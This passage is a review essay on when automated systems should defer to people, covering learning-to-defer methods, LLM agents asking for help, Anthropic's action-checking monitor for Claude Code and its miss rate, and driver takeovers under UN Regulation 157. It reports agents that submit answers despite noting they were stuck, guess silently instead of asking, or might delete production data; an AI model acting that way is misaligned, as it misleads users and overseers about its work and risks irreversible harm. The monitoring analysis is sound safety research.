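Most of the improvement came from learning when the expert usually tires. In the simulated version of the photograph test, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert suddenly did worse than the usual pattern predicted, but even with a 15-point drop it added no more than 0.58 points. The method may therefore adapt less well to an unusual day than to ordinary fatigue.

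A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also gets no evidence that the expert has recovered, because it can check the expert only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to find out. They also warn that giving the machine more cases when people are tired reduces human oversight, which is harmful if the machine is making mistakes.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that includes this kind of exploration. Experts can come and go, their reliability can change, and the system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. It occasionally picks an option at random to keep learning about the others. Under certain assumptions, its total excess loss compared with the best fixed rule grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) after T cases. This limit, averaged per case,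 shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many cases.

That guarantee applies to the total over a long series of cases, and the method scales penalties so that no single mistake counts for more than 1. One disastrous error among a million cases would barely affect the total, so a system could satisfy the guarantee and still get the most important case wrong.

### Too many experts

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the system worse, even though it can ignore the bad ones. They trained an image classifier together with simulated "dog experts", each of whom was right 85% of the time on five breeds, 75% on other breeds, and no better than chance on everything else. As they added experts with new specialities, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

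The cause is the formula that rewards "defer" whenever an expert is right. With several experts, each has its own output, and the outputs for all classes and experts must sum to 1. Suppose the two likeliest classes have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the ideal outputs for these classes are 0.33 and 0.22. With ten such experts, they are 0.067 and 0.044. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02, so a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong.

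Liu and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each example. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this penalizes every other expert who was right. An expert whose score starts slightly higher by chance gets the reward, which raises its score and leads to more rewards, while a rare specialist may drop out of use. Montreuil and colleagues' method gives each expert a separate output that does not compete with the rest, and in their comparison it was the only method that stayed stable as the number of experts grew.

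This technical disagreement matters for unusual events. A hospital might keep a specialist in tropical diseases on its list for the one patient a year who needs her. If training has suppressed her score, the system will send that patient to a generalist, with little effect on its average accuracy.

### A new kind of case

A threshold tuned on past cases has a measured error rate only for the kinds of case in the test data. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 60 examples without an error to show with 95% confidence that the machine errs in less than 5% of a certain kind of case, as a threshold of 0.95 requires, and about 100 to show that the expert errs in less than 3%. For an event that has never happened, there are no examples, so any error rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the data for both the machine and the expert.

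Learning to defer has the same problem, because its estimate of the expert's accuracy also comes from a learned model. Hein and colleagues' proof about confidence far from the data should also apply to a ReLU network with an extra "defer" output. Far enough from the training data, the network will assign almost all of its probability to one output. That output could be "defer" or one of the classes, and the training data does not determine which.

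The method could even be worse than a simple threshold. If experts did badly on odd-looking images in the past, perhaps because those images came from a faulty scanner, the system may learn not to send such images to experts. A new disease might look odd in a similar way, and the case would then not reach the people most likely to recognise it as something new.

There is still a good argument for sending such cases to a person. Both Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who have information that the machine lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or yesterday's news. The person also doesn't have to be much more accurate than the machine. If an error costs 1,000 and a referral costs 50, referral breaks even when the person is right 5 percentage points more often. If an error costs 1,000,000, an advantage of 0.005 points is enough. A designer who is unsure how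 accurate either would be could reasonably make referral the default for anything that looks unfamiliar, provided that a detector flags it and somebody is free to respond.

For cases that no detector flags, the operator can send a random sample of confident decisions to a person. This works well for common errors. If a system decides 10,000 cases a day and people check 1% of them, or 100 cases, they will soon find a fault that affects one case in 50. But a kind of event that occurs once in 100,000 cases would appear in the sample about once every 1,000 days.

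## When robots and language-model agents should stop and ask

A system that reads a mammogram chooses one answer from a short list. A robot tidying a kitchen may make hundreds of decisions in a row, and so may a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions such as editing files. Nobody can list all the possible actions in advance, and each action changes the situation for the next one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can cause harm before anyone reviews them.

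Small error rates also compound. If each step has a 99% chance of success and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. With the same average error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success could be anywhere from zero, if every task contained exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same 1% of tasks. Real errors often cluster, because a wrong assumption at the start spoils many later steps. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it.

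Asking for help raises these odds only if the agent asks at the right steps. If errors are independent, questions that prevented half of them would raise the success rate from 37% to 61%. The questions would have to prevent nine errors in ten to raise it to 90%.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that has a language model write the missing list of answers. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as confidence scores.

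The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which uses past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. Ren and colleagues calculated it from 400 scenarios with known right answers. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.05 to each of the others, two options remain, so the robot asks a person to choose between them. If only one remained, the robot would act without asking.

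If the designer sets a target of 85%, the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, because it fails only when the right option is missing from the set. There is a 1% chance that this guarantee doesn't hold because the 400 examples happened to be unrepresentative. The guarantee applies even if the model is poorly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

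Tasks with several steps need a different calculation, because the robot's action at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the score is 0.4. A cut-off calculated from these scores keeps the right option in the set at every step in the promised share of tasks, so the guarantee does not weaken with each step. The robot asks more questions in longer tasks, because the lowest of many probabilities tends to be lower. This lowers the cut-off and leaves more wrong options in the sets.

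In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked less often than a simpler method with a similar success rate, which asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. But KnowNo still asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so the robot seldom finished a task by itself.

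The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. In an office kitchen, KnowNo reached a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, below its 85% target, because the robot sometimes failed to execute the plan.

The biggest limit for unprecedented events is that new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", does not reliably cover other scenarios because its probability comes from the same model. If the model gives 0.95 to a wrong action and 0.01 to the fifth option, the robot will carry out the wrong action without asking.

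### Asking for an answer or for a demonstration

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. Their robot generates several possible movements, and a learned model predicts what the camera would show after each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the predictions in words and chooses among them or picks "none of the above". The robot again uses conformal prediction to narrow the options. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction.

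This separates a question that takes seconds to answer ("left or right?") from a request for help that takes much more work. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over methods that do not calibrate the vision-language model. But the system still depends on its learned predictions of what will happen. If it predicts that a block will slide into a hole where it would actually jam, "none of the above" will look like the wrong choice.

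*INSIGHT* (2025) covers help requests from robots that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and *ENCP* (2026) covers conformal prediction for robots that navigate by verbal directions.

### How often agents stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from everyday use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also rose with task complexity, but less steeply.

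Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns, which are stretches of work by the agent that typically last about 45 seconds, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every action beforehand to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

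The increase in questions is some evidence that Claude responds to its own uncertainty, but harder tasks also have more steps, which give it more occasions to ask. Many of the stops had little to do with low confidence. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to obtain passwords or access (12%). Anthropic acknowledges that the data do not show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. The data also come from one company, which used its own model to do the classification.

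### Whether agents ask at the right moments

A benchmark can test this by removing information that the agent needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. Each task lacked three to five pieces of information, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing information. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

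| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that models could often solve by guessing, and required an agent to resolve every gap to pass. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If its chance of resolving each gap were independent of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time.

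The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A separate program that acted on these signs of doubt could have helped in such cases, but it would have had little to act on in the GPT models' failures.

Agents could not have asked about everything at the start, because most gaps became apparent only during the work. With only the task description and no access to the database, Claude found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

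Later results from the first half of 2026 show only modest progress without special instructions. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 24.3%, a difference within the margin of error. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial programming agents with stronger instructions to ask questions and an extra tool for asking them. Success rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Codex, at least, could evidently ask useful questions when pushed. However, every task in the benchmark has gaps, so an instruction like "you will fail if you do not ask" is always good advice there. In ordinary work, it might produce many needless questions.

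Training may be a better remedy. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, so it is less likely that the model had only memorised which database details tend to be missing.

Tests that count only successes can miss cases where an agent guessed instead of asking. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes a review of runs in which agents had to identify an item that a user wanted on a website. In 20 of 23 successes by one model and 18 of 21 by another, the agent correctly guessed the item while at least two readings of the request were still plausible. A user who saw only the result would have had no reason to trust the agent less next time.

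### Confidence, stakes and irreversibility

An agent could stop and ask when its confidence is low, when a mistake would do great harm, or when it could not undo the action. Suppose a programming agent is about to delete a database that customers use because it is sure the database is a test copy. A low-confidence trigger would not stop it. A high-stakes trigger would also fail if the agent estimated the stakes itself, since it believes the data are worthless. The estimate would have to come from elsewhere, such as a label that an engineer attached to the database. A rule to ask before any permanent deletion would stop the agent despite its mistake, because the rule applies to test copies too.

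Under Chow's rule, a higher penalty for errors makes the system ask more often, but a model that is wrong can still be confident enough to act. A rule to ask before irreversible actions does not use confidence, so it is the best of the three triggers when confidence is wrong, provided that something other than the agent's own judgement determines which actions are irreversible. Errors also do less harm when actions are reversible, because people can repair a silent failure even if they discover it the next day.

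Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a separate model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. It applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending out internal data and disabling logs. The model reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot affect its decision.

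In tests on 10,000 real actions, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of dangerous ones, but that figure comes from 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Irreversibility was evidently easier to detect than consent, so an agent has reason to ask the user instead of inferring permission from earlier messages.

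An agent that asks before every irreversible action may not need to ask often. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by software agents. This rule suits robots and vehicles less well, because a car cannot take back a turn at a junction, and waiting there for permission may be dangerous.

A rule that requires an agent to ask before irreversible actions can also fail in an unprecedented event. Such a rule might let the agent delete a file without asking because a nightly backup can restore it. If the backup has silently failed, the deletion is permanent. This weakness is still narrower than that of relying on model confidence, because engineers can check whether a backup exists before each deletion without knowing what might make it fail.

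### Too many approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval before every action by default, which would seem safer than asking only sometimes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

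Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes do not explain why people who had already seen many prompts did worse. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automatic check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

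A needless question takes a few seconds to answer and makes the person less likely to notice a question that matters. If a designer makes the system ask more often in order to catch a rare event, the system may ask in time but the user may approve the action anyway.

Fewer and larger requests may work better. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though plans may simply give them more to disagree with. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so people step in when the agent has repeatedly failed to find an acceptable action.

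### What a request should contain

A person who receives a request may not have looked at the task for an hour. They need to know what the agent has done so far, what it is unsure about, what it could do next and how long they have to answer. For the vague instruction to "clean up old branches", one of Anthropic's examples, a useful request might read:

> I have deleted 14 old branches from your computer. Another 46 are on the shared server, where I can't restore them after deletion, and I don't know whether you meant those too. I can delete them, list them for you to check, or leave them alone. I'll leave them alone until you answer, but I need to know before I publish the new version at 4 p.m.

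A yes-or-no prompt that showed only the delete command would leave the user to work all this out. The question also has to address the right uncertainty. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control, deducts 4 points out of 10 if a model's questions miss the most important unknown. The user could easily say which branches are oldest, but the answer would not settle whether the server was included.

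Timing matters even when the agent can wait, because an answer becomes less useful the longer the agent works on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by leaving out part of the instructions and supplying it at different points in the task. On one set of tasks, when the goal was missing, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they received it after 10% of the work and 50% of the time if they received it after 30%. After 70%, the success rate was 39%, about the same as if they had never received it.

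When the missing part was the source of the data, the success rate was 46% with an early answer, 36% with an answer at the halfway point, 25% with a very late answer and 33% with no answer. By these figures, most of the benefit was gone by halfway, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that such answers keep their value until about then. Some of these groups were small, and on software repairs a late answer about a missing rule still helped, so no single deadline applies to all questions.

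Agents that chose for themselves when to ask did not follow this pattern. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is much too late for a question about the goal.

When an agent asks a person for help in an unfamiliar situation, its description of the problem may be wrong, and all the options it offers may rest on the same mistake. The request should therefore include the evidence, such as the camera picture or the exact command, and let the person give an answer that is not on the list. For example, someone who can see that the "test" database received a customer order two minutes ago can reject the agent's description of the problem along with its options.

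## Taking over a moving vehicle in seconds

United Nations rules allow automated lane keeping at speeds up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 36 metres every second while its driver works out what has gone wrong. The handover works only if the system detects its limit far enough ahead and the driver can do several things in the time that remains.

### From the request to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message on a phone. The lane markings ahead have worn away, and the software detects that it will soon be unable to follow the lane. The handover then goes roughly like this:

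| Step | What happens | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The system detects its limit and issues a takeover request | The time budget and the takeover time both start |
| Looking up | The driver notices the signal and looks at the road | Time until the eyes reach the road |
| Getting ready | The driver puts the phone down and takes hold of the wheel | Time until the hands are on the wheel |
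| Understanding | The driver works out what is happening and chooses a response | Mirror checks, but little else directly |
| Acting | The driver steers or brakes | The takeover time ends |
| Stabilising | The driver settles the car's speed and lane position | Braking force, swerving, distance to other vehicles |

The steps overlap, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, therefore defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, not when the hands reach the wheel. Researchers usually take this to be the moment when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%.

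SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, grades driving automation in levels according to how much the driver has to do. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. The driver can therefore notice a problem that the software has missed. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system monitors the road, and the driver may do something else, such as read, until it issues a takeover request. A driver who is reading depends on the system to detect its own limits.

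### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends on how urgent drivers think the takeover is, as well as on how fast they can react.

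Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which makes it easier to identify causes:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
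| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

(The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies.) Age had no consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the conditions together. It gives an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a driver who is doing a visual task with free hands and gets an audible request for an urgent Level 3 takeover. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to take other road users into account multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the estimate is about 3.25 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 117 metres.

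Drivers would probably need more time than these averages to take over in an unprecedented event. Most of the studies tested each participant under more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. The averages also exclude participants who never reacted. A driver who meets something strange on the road after months without a takeover request has had no practice and no reason to expect one.

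Only 5 of the 129 experiments used real cars. Liang and colleagues compare the average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds that they calculate for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Drivers may hurry less in a simulator because nobody gets hurt, but the two sets of takeovers also differed in their drivers, tasks and situations. Within the 129 experiments, the realism of the equipment made little difference, with averages of 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators and 2.57 seconds in the group with moving simulators and real cars.

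An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers had a time budget of 10 seconds and took over in 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. In another, with no urgency, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

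### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

To estimate the buffer, they collected experiments that had recommended a time budget. Three of these show how much the recommendations vary:

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times | Recommended budget |
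|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.1 and 2.9 s | At least 7 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6 s | At least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 s | 15 s |

Across the experiments that reported takeover times, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budget left them another 6 seconds. Most of that budget therefore comes after the driver's first action, while they are still working out the situation and steadying the car.

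The 6 seconds may be an underestimate. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have been better. But if a request comes very early, drivers may look up, see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, though they have not yet measured this curve.

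The system can give the driver more time to take over only when it can predict that it will reach its limit. For example, it can announce a motorway exit a minute ahead. When an unfamiliar object comes into sensor range, the time available depends on the object's distance and the car's speed, regardless of how much time the driver needs.

### Fast takeovers that go badly

A driver who brakes hard after one second takes over faster than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after four, but may be hit from behind. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which takeover time and takeover quality seemed to be independent, and another in which drivers needed 40 seconds to stabilise the car.

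Researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, including lane position, sideways acceleration, heart rate and how comfortable the driver felt. Some conflict. For example, hard braking can keep a car far from the obstacle ahead, which counts as safe on one measure, but make the ride unpleasant and the driver less willing to trust the system.

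Time to collision, one of the most common indicators, is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 3 seconds.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) used this measure on everyday driving with Level 2 systems. They collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, with matching vehicle data, and manually checked 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. The system had usually issued no takeover request, so they measured time from the moment it switched off. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

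In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off and the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

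The 78.5% does not mean that four takeovers in five were dangerous, because the time to collision can fall at first even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, a constant relative deceleration of c²/2s is just enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds twice that, c²/s. In the example with a 30-metre gap, those values are 1.7 and 3.3 m/s². A driver who calmly braked at 2.5 m/s² would stop closing in with 10 metres to spare, although the time to collision would fall at first. A group of 323 takeovers, which the researchers classified as rapid closing when they reviewed safety-critical cases, is more worrying. In 40% of these, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

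In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show whether a sensor, the software or the logging was at fault. If the driving system itself had failed to register the vehicle, it might well have failed silently, without requesting a takeover. These drivers intervened anyway, because Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching. A Level 3 driver reading a message could easily have missed the same vehicle.

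The data are also limited because the clips came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving and recording system whose users may not drive like other people. The collection contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have intervened but didn't.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets legal requirements for this kind of handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself as part of an automatic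 stop.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must come as soon as the system detects the event. The system keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a standstill. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

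In 10 seconds at 130 km/h, a car travels

130 / 3.6 × 10 ≈ 361 metres

which is much farther than its sensors have to reach:

| Speed | Distance travelled in 10 s | Minimum forward detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

A bend, a hilltop or the lorry in front can hide a hazard from the driver and from any sensor, however good.

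The regulation bases the detection ranges on automatic braking at 5 m/s². From 130 km/h, a car braking at this rate stops in about 130 metres, so a range of 150 metres leaves roughly half a second for the system to respond. If the car detected a stopped lorry at 150 metres and left the braking to a driver with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, it would travel 98 metres before the driver acted. Stopping in the remaining 52 metres would require a deceleration of more than 12 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot produce even on a dry road.

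The regulation does not rely on the driver in such a case. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and it must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve, when a collision is imminent. The 10 seconds are useful for limits that the car can approach safely, such as fading lane markings or worsening weather. If something unprecedented appears 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at motorway speed, the car has to avoid it automatically, and the driver can at best deal with what follows. Such a system needs to brake for obstacles it can't identify, because there is no time for a human to identify them.

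The definition of an unplanned event is also narrow, covering only events that are "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening". The examples, which include roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a truck, are at most grey swans. Another clause requires the system to recognise all situations in which it needs to hand over, but the theory of out-of-distribution detection shows that no detector can guarantee this for every kind of novelty. Manufacturers have to declare the types of situation that will trigger a demand, so inspectors can at least test those.

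Most of the triggers are specific conditions rather than a general confidence score. The system must demand that the driver take over if a failure affects its operation, if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the belt, or if the road or weather no longer allows it to operate. An engineer can test each of these conditions separately, but a fixed list leaves out any that nobody thought of.

### Newer rules for automated driving

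In June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those that need no driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185, covering everything from small vehicles to buses and lorries. The regulation requires a safety management system at the manufacturer and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the automated driving system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

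A safety case could in principle cover more than a fixed list, because the manufacturer has to argue that the whole system is safe. Its coverage would still depend on what the manufacturer and assessors thought to include.

The new framework allows control to be handed to a person. A British proposal of April 2026, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how automated cars respond to people directing traffic. Cars with one class of automated driving feature could transfer control to a "fallback user". Other options include remote intervention and letting the person directing traffic drive the car. Handing control to the fallback user is a good choice here because a person can usually understand improvised hand signals, and a car waiting for instructions is probably slow or stationary.

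In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, asks regulators to define the fallback user's role clearly and says that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. That principle would be hard to apply if a handover gave most people too little time to take over, because the driver would formally be in control when a crash could no longer be avoided.

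### Warnings, displays and shared control

The evidence is strongest for graded warnings. A light alone is a poor takeover request because a driver looking at a screen may not see it, and adding sound or vibration saves more than a second. United Nations rules require a visual signal with sound or vibration from the start. Within 4 seconds, the warning must intensify and include vibration, unless the car is stationary. More elaborate signals have done less to speed up takeovers. Zhang and colleagues found that indicating the direction of the hazard barely changed takeover time, although it might still help drivers choose the right response.

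Designers can also change what drivers do before the request. Holding a device adds over a second to takeover time, while a visual task with free hands adds about 0.3 seconds, so Zhang and colleagues suggest moving tasks from handheld devices to a fixed or head-up display. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens as soon as it issues a takeover request, but this doesn't stop a film playing on the driver's phone.

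A continuous display of uncertainty, such as a bar or a coloured strip of light, would show the driver how confident the system is, so a drop in confidence would give some warning before the formal request to take over. The indirect evidence for such displays is mixed. Drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner, but lights in drivers' peripheral vision that showed the state of the automation or its surroundings had almost no effect on takeover time.

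A display of the model's confidence has the same weaknesses as the confidence score it shows. In worsening rain, confidence may fall gradually and the driver may look up in time. If the model failed while its confidence stayed high, the display would stay green, and a driver who had learned to trust it might be less likely to check the road. A display of measurable conditions, such as the current range of the sensors, would cover fewer kinds of failure but would be less likely to give a false reading.

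In shared control, the car goes on helping while the driver takes over. Without this help, a driver who took the wheel in the middle of a bend would have to apply the right steering force immediately. Regulation 157 lets the system reduce its steering support gradually after the driver has taken over, and automatic emergency braking must stay on. Wang and Zhou argue for assessing collision risk throughout this period, because the driver's braking is still building up. Their data support the need for help from the car but do not test whether it works. If the driver steers around an object the system has not detected, steering support could push the wrong way, so the driver must be able to overpower it easily.

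Pakdamanian and colleagues tried to predict bad takeovers before the car asked the driver to take control. Their system, DeepTake, combined questionnaire answers with data on the vehicle and the driver's current task, eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. In a driving simulator, it used data from the 10 seconds before each request to predict whether the driver would respond (96% accuracy), how fast (93%, in three categories) and how well (83%, also in three categories). A car could use these predictions to tell a driver absorbed in a book to put it down while the road was still clear.

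That is a sensible use, because a wrong prediction does little harm if it only triggers a reminder. Using the prediction to shorten the time budget would be riskier. DeepTake is a learned model, trained on simulated driving and a few kinds of task, and it got about one in six of its quality predictions wrong. An unprecedented event could fall outside the training data of both the car's model of the road and its model of the driver.

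### Giving control back to the car

Once the difficult stretch is over, the driver will usually want the car to drive again. Mistakes are easy then because both directions of the handover use the same wheel and pedals, and perhaps the same button. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another. For example, a driver might press the button, hear a click and pick up the phone, although the system has not switched on.

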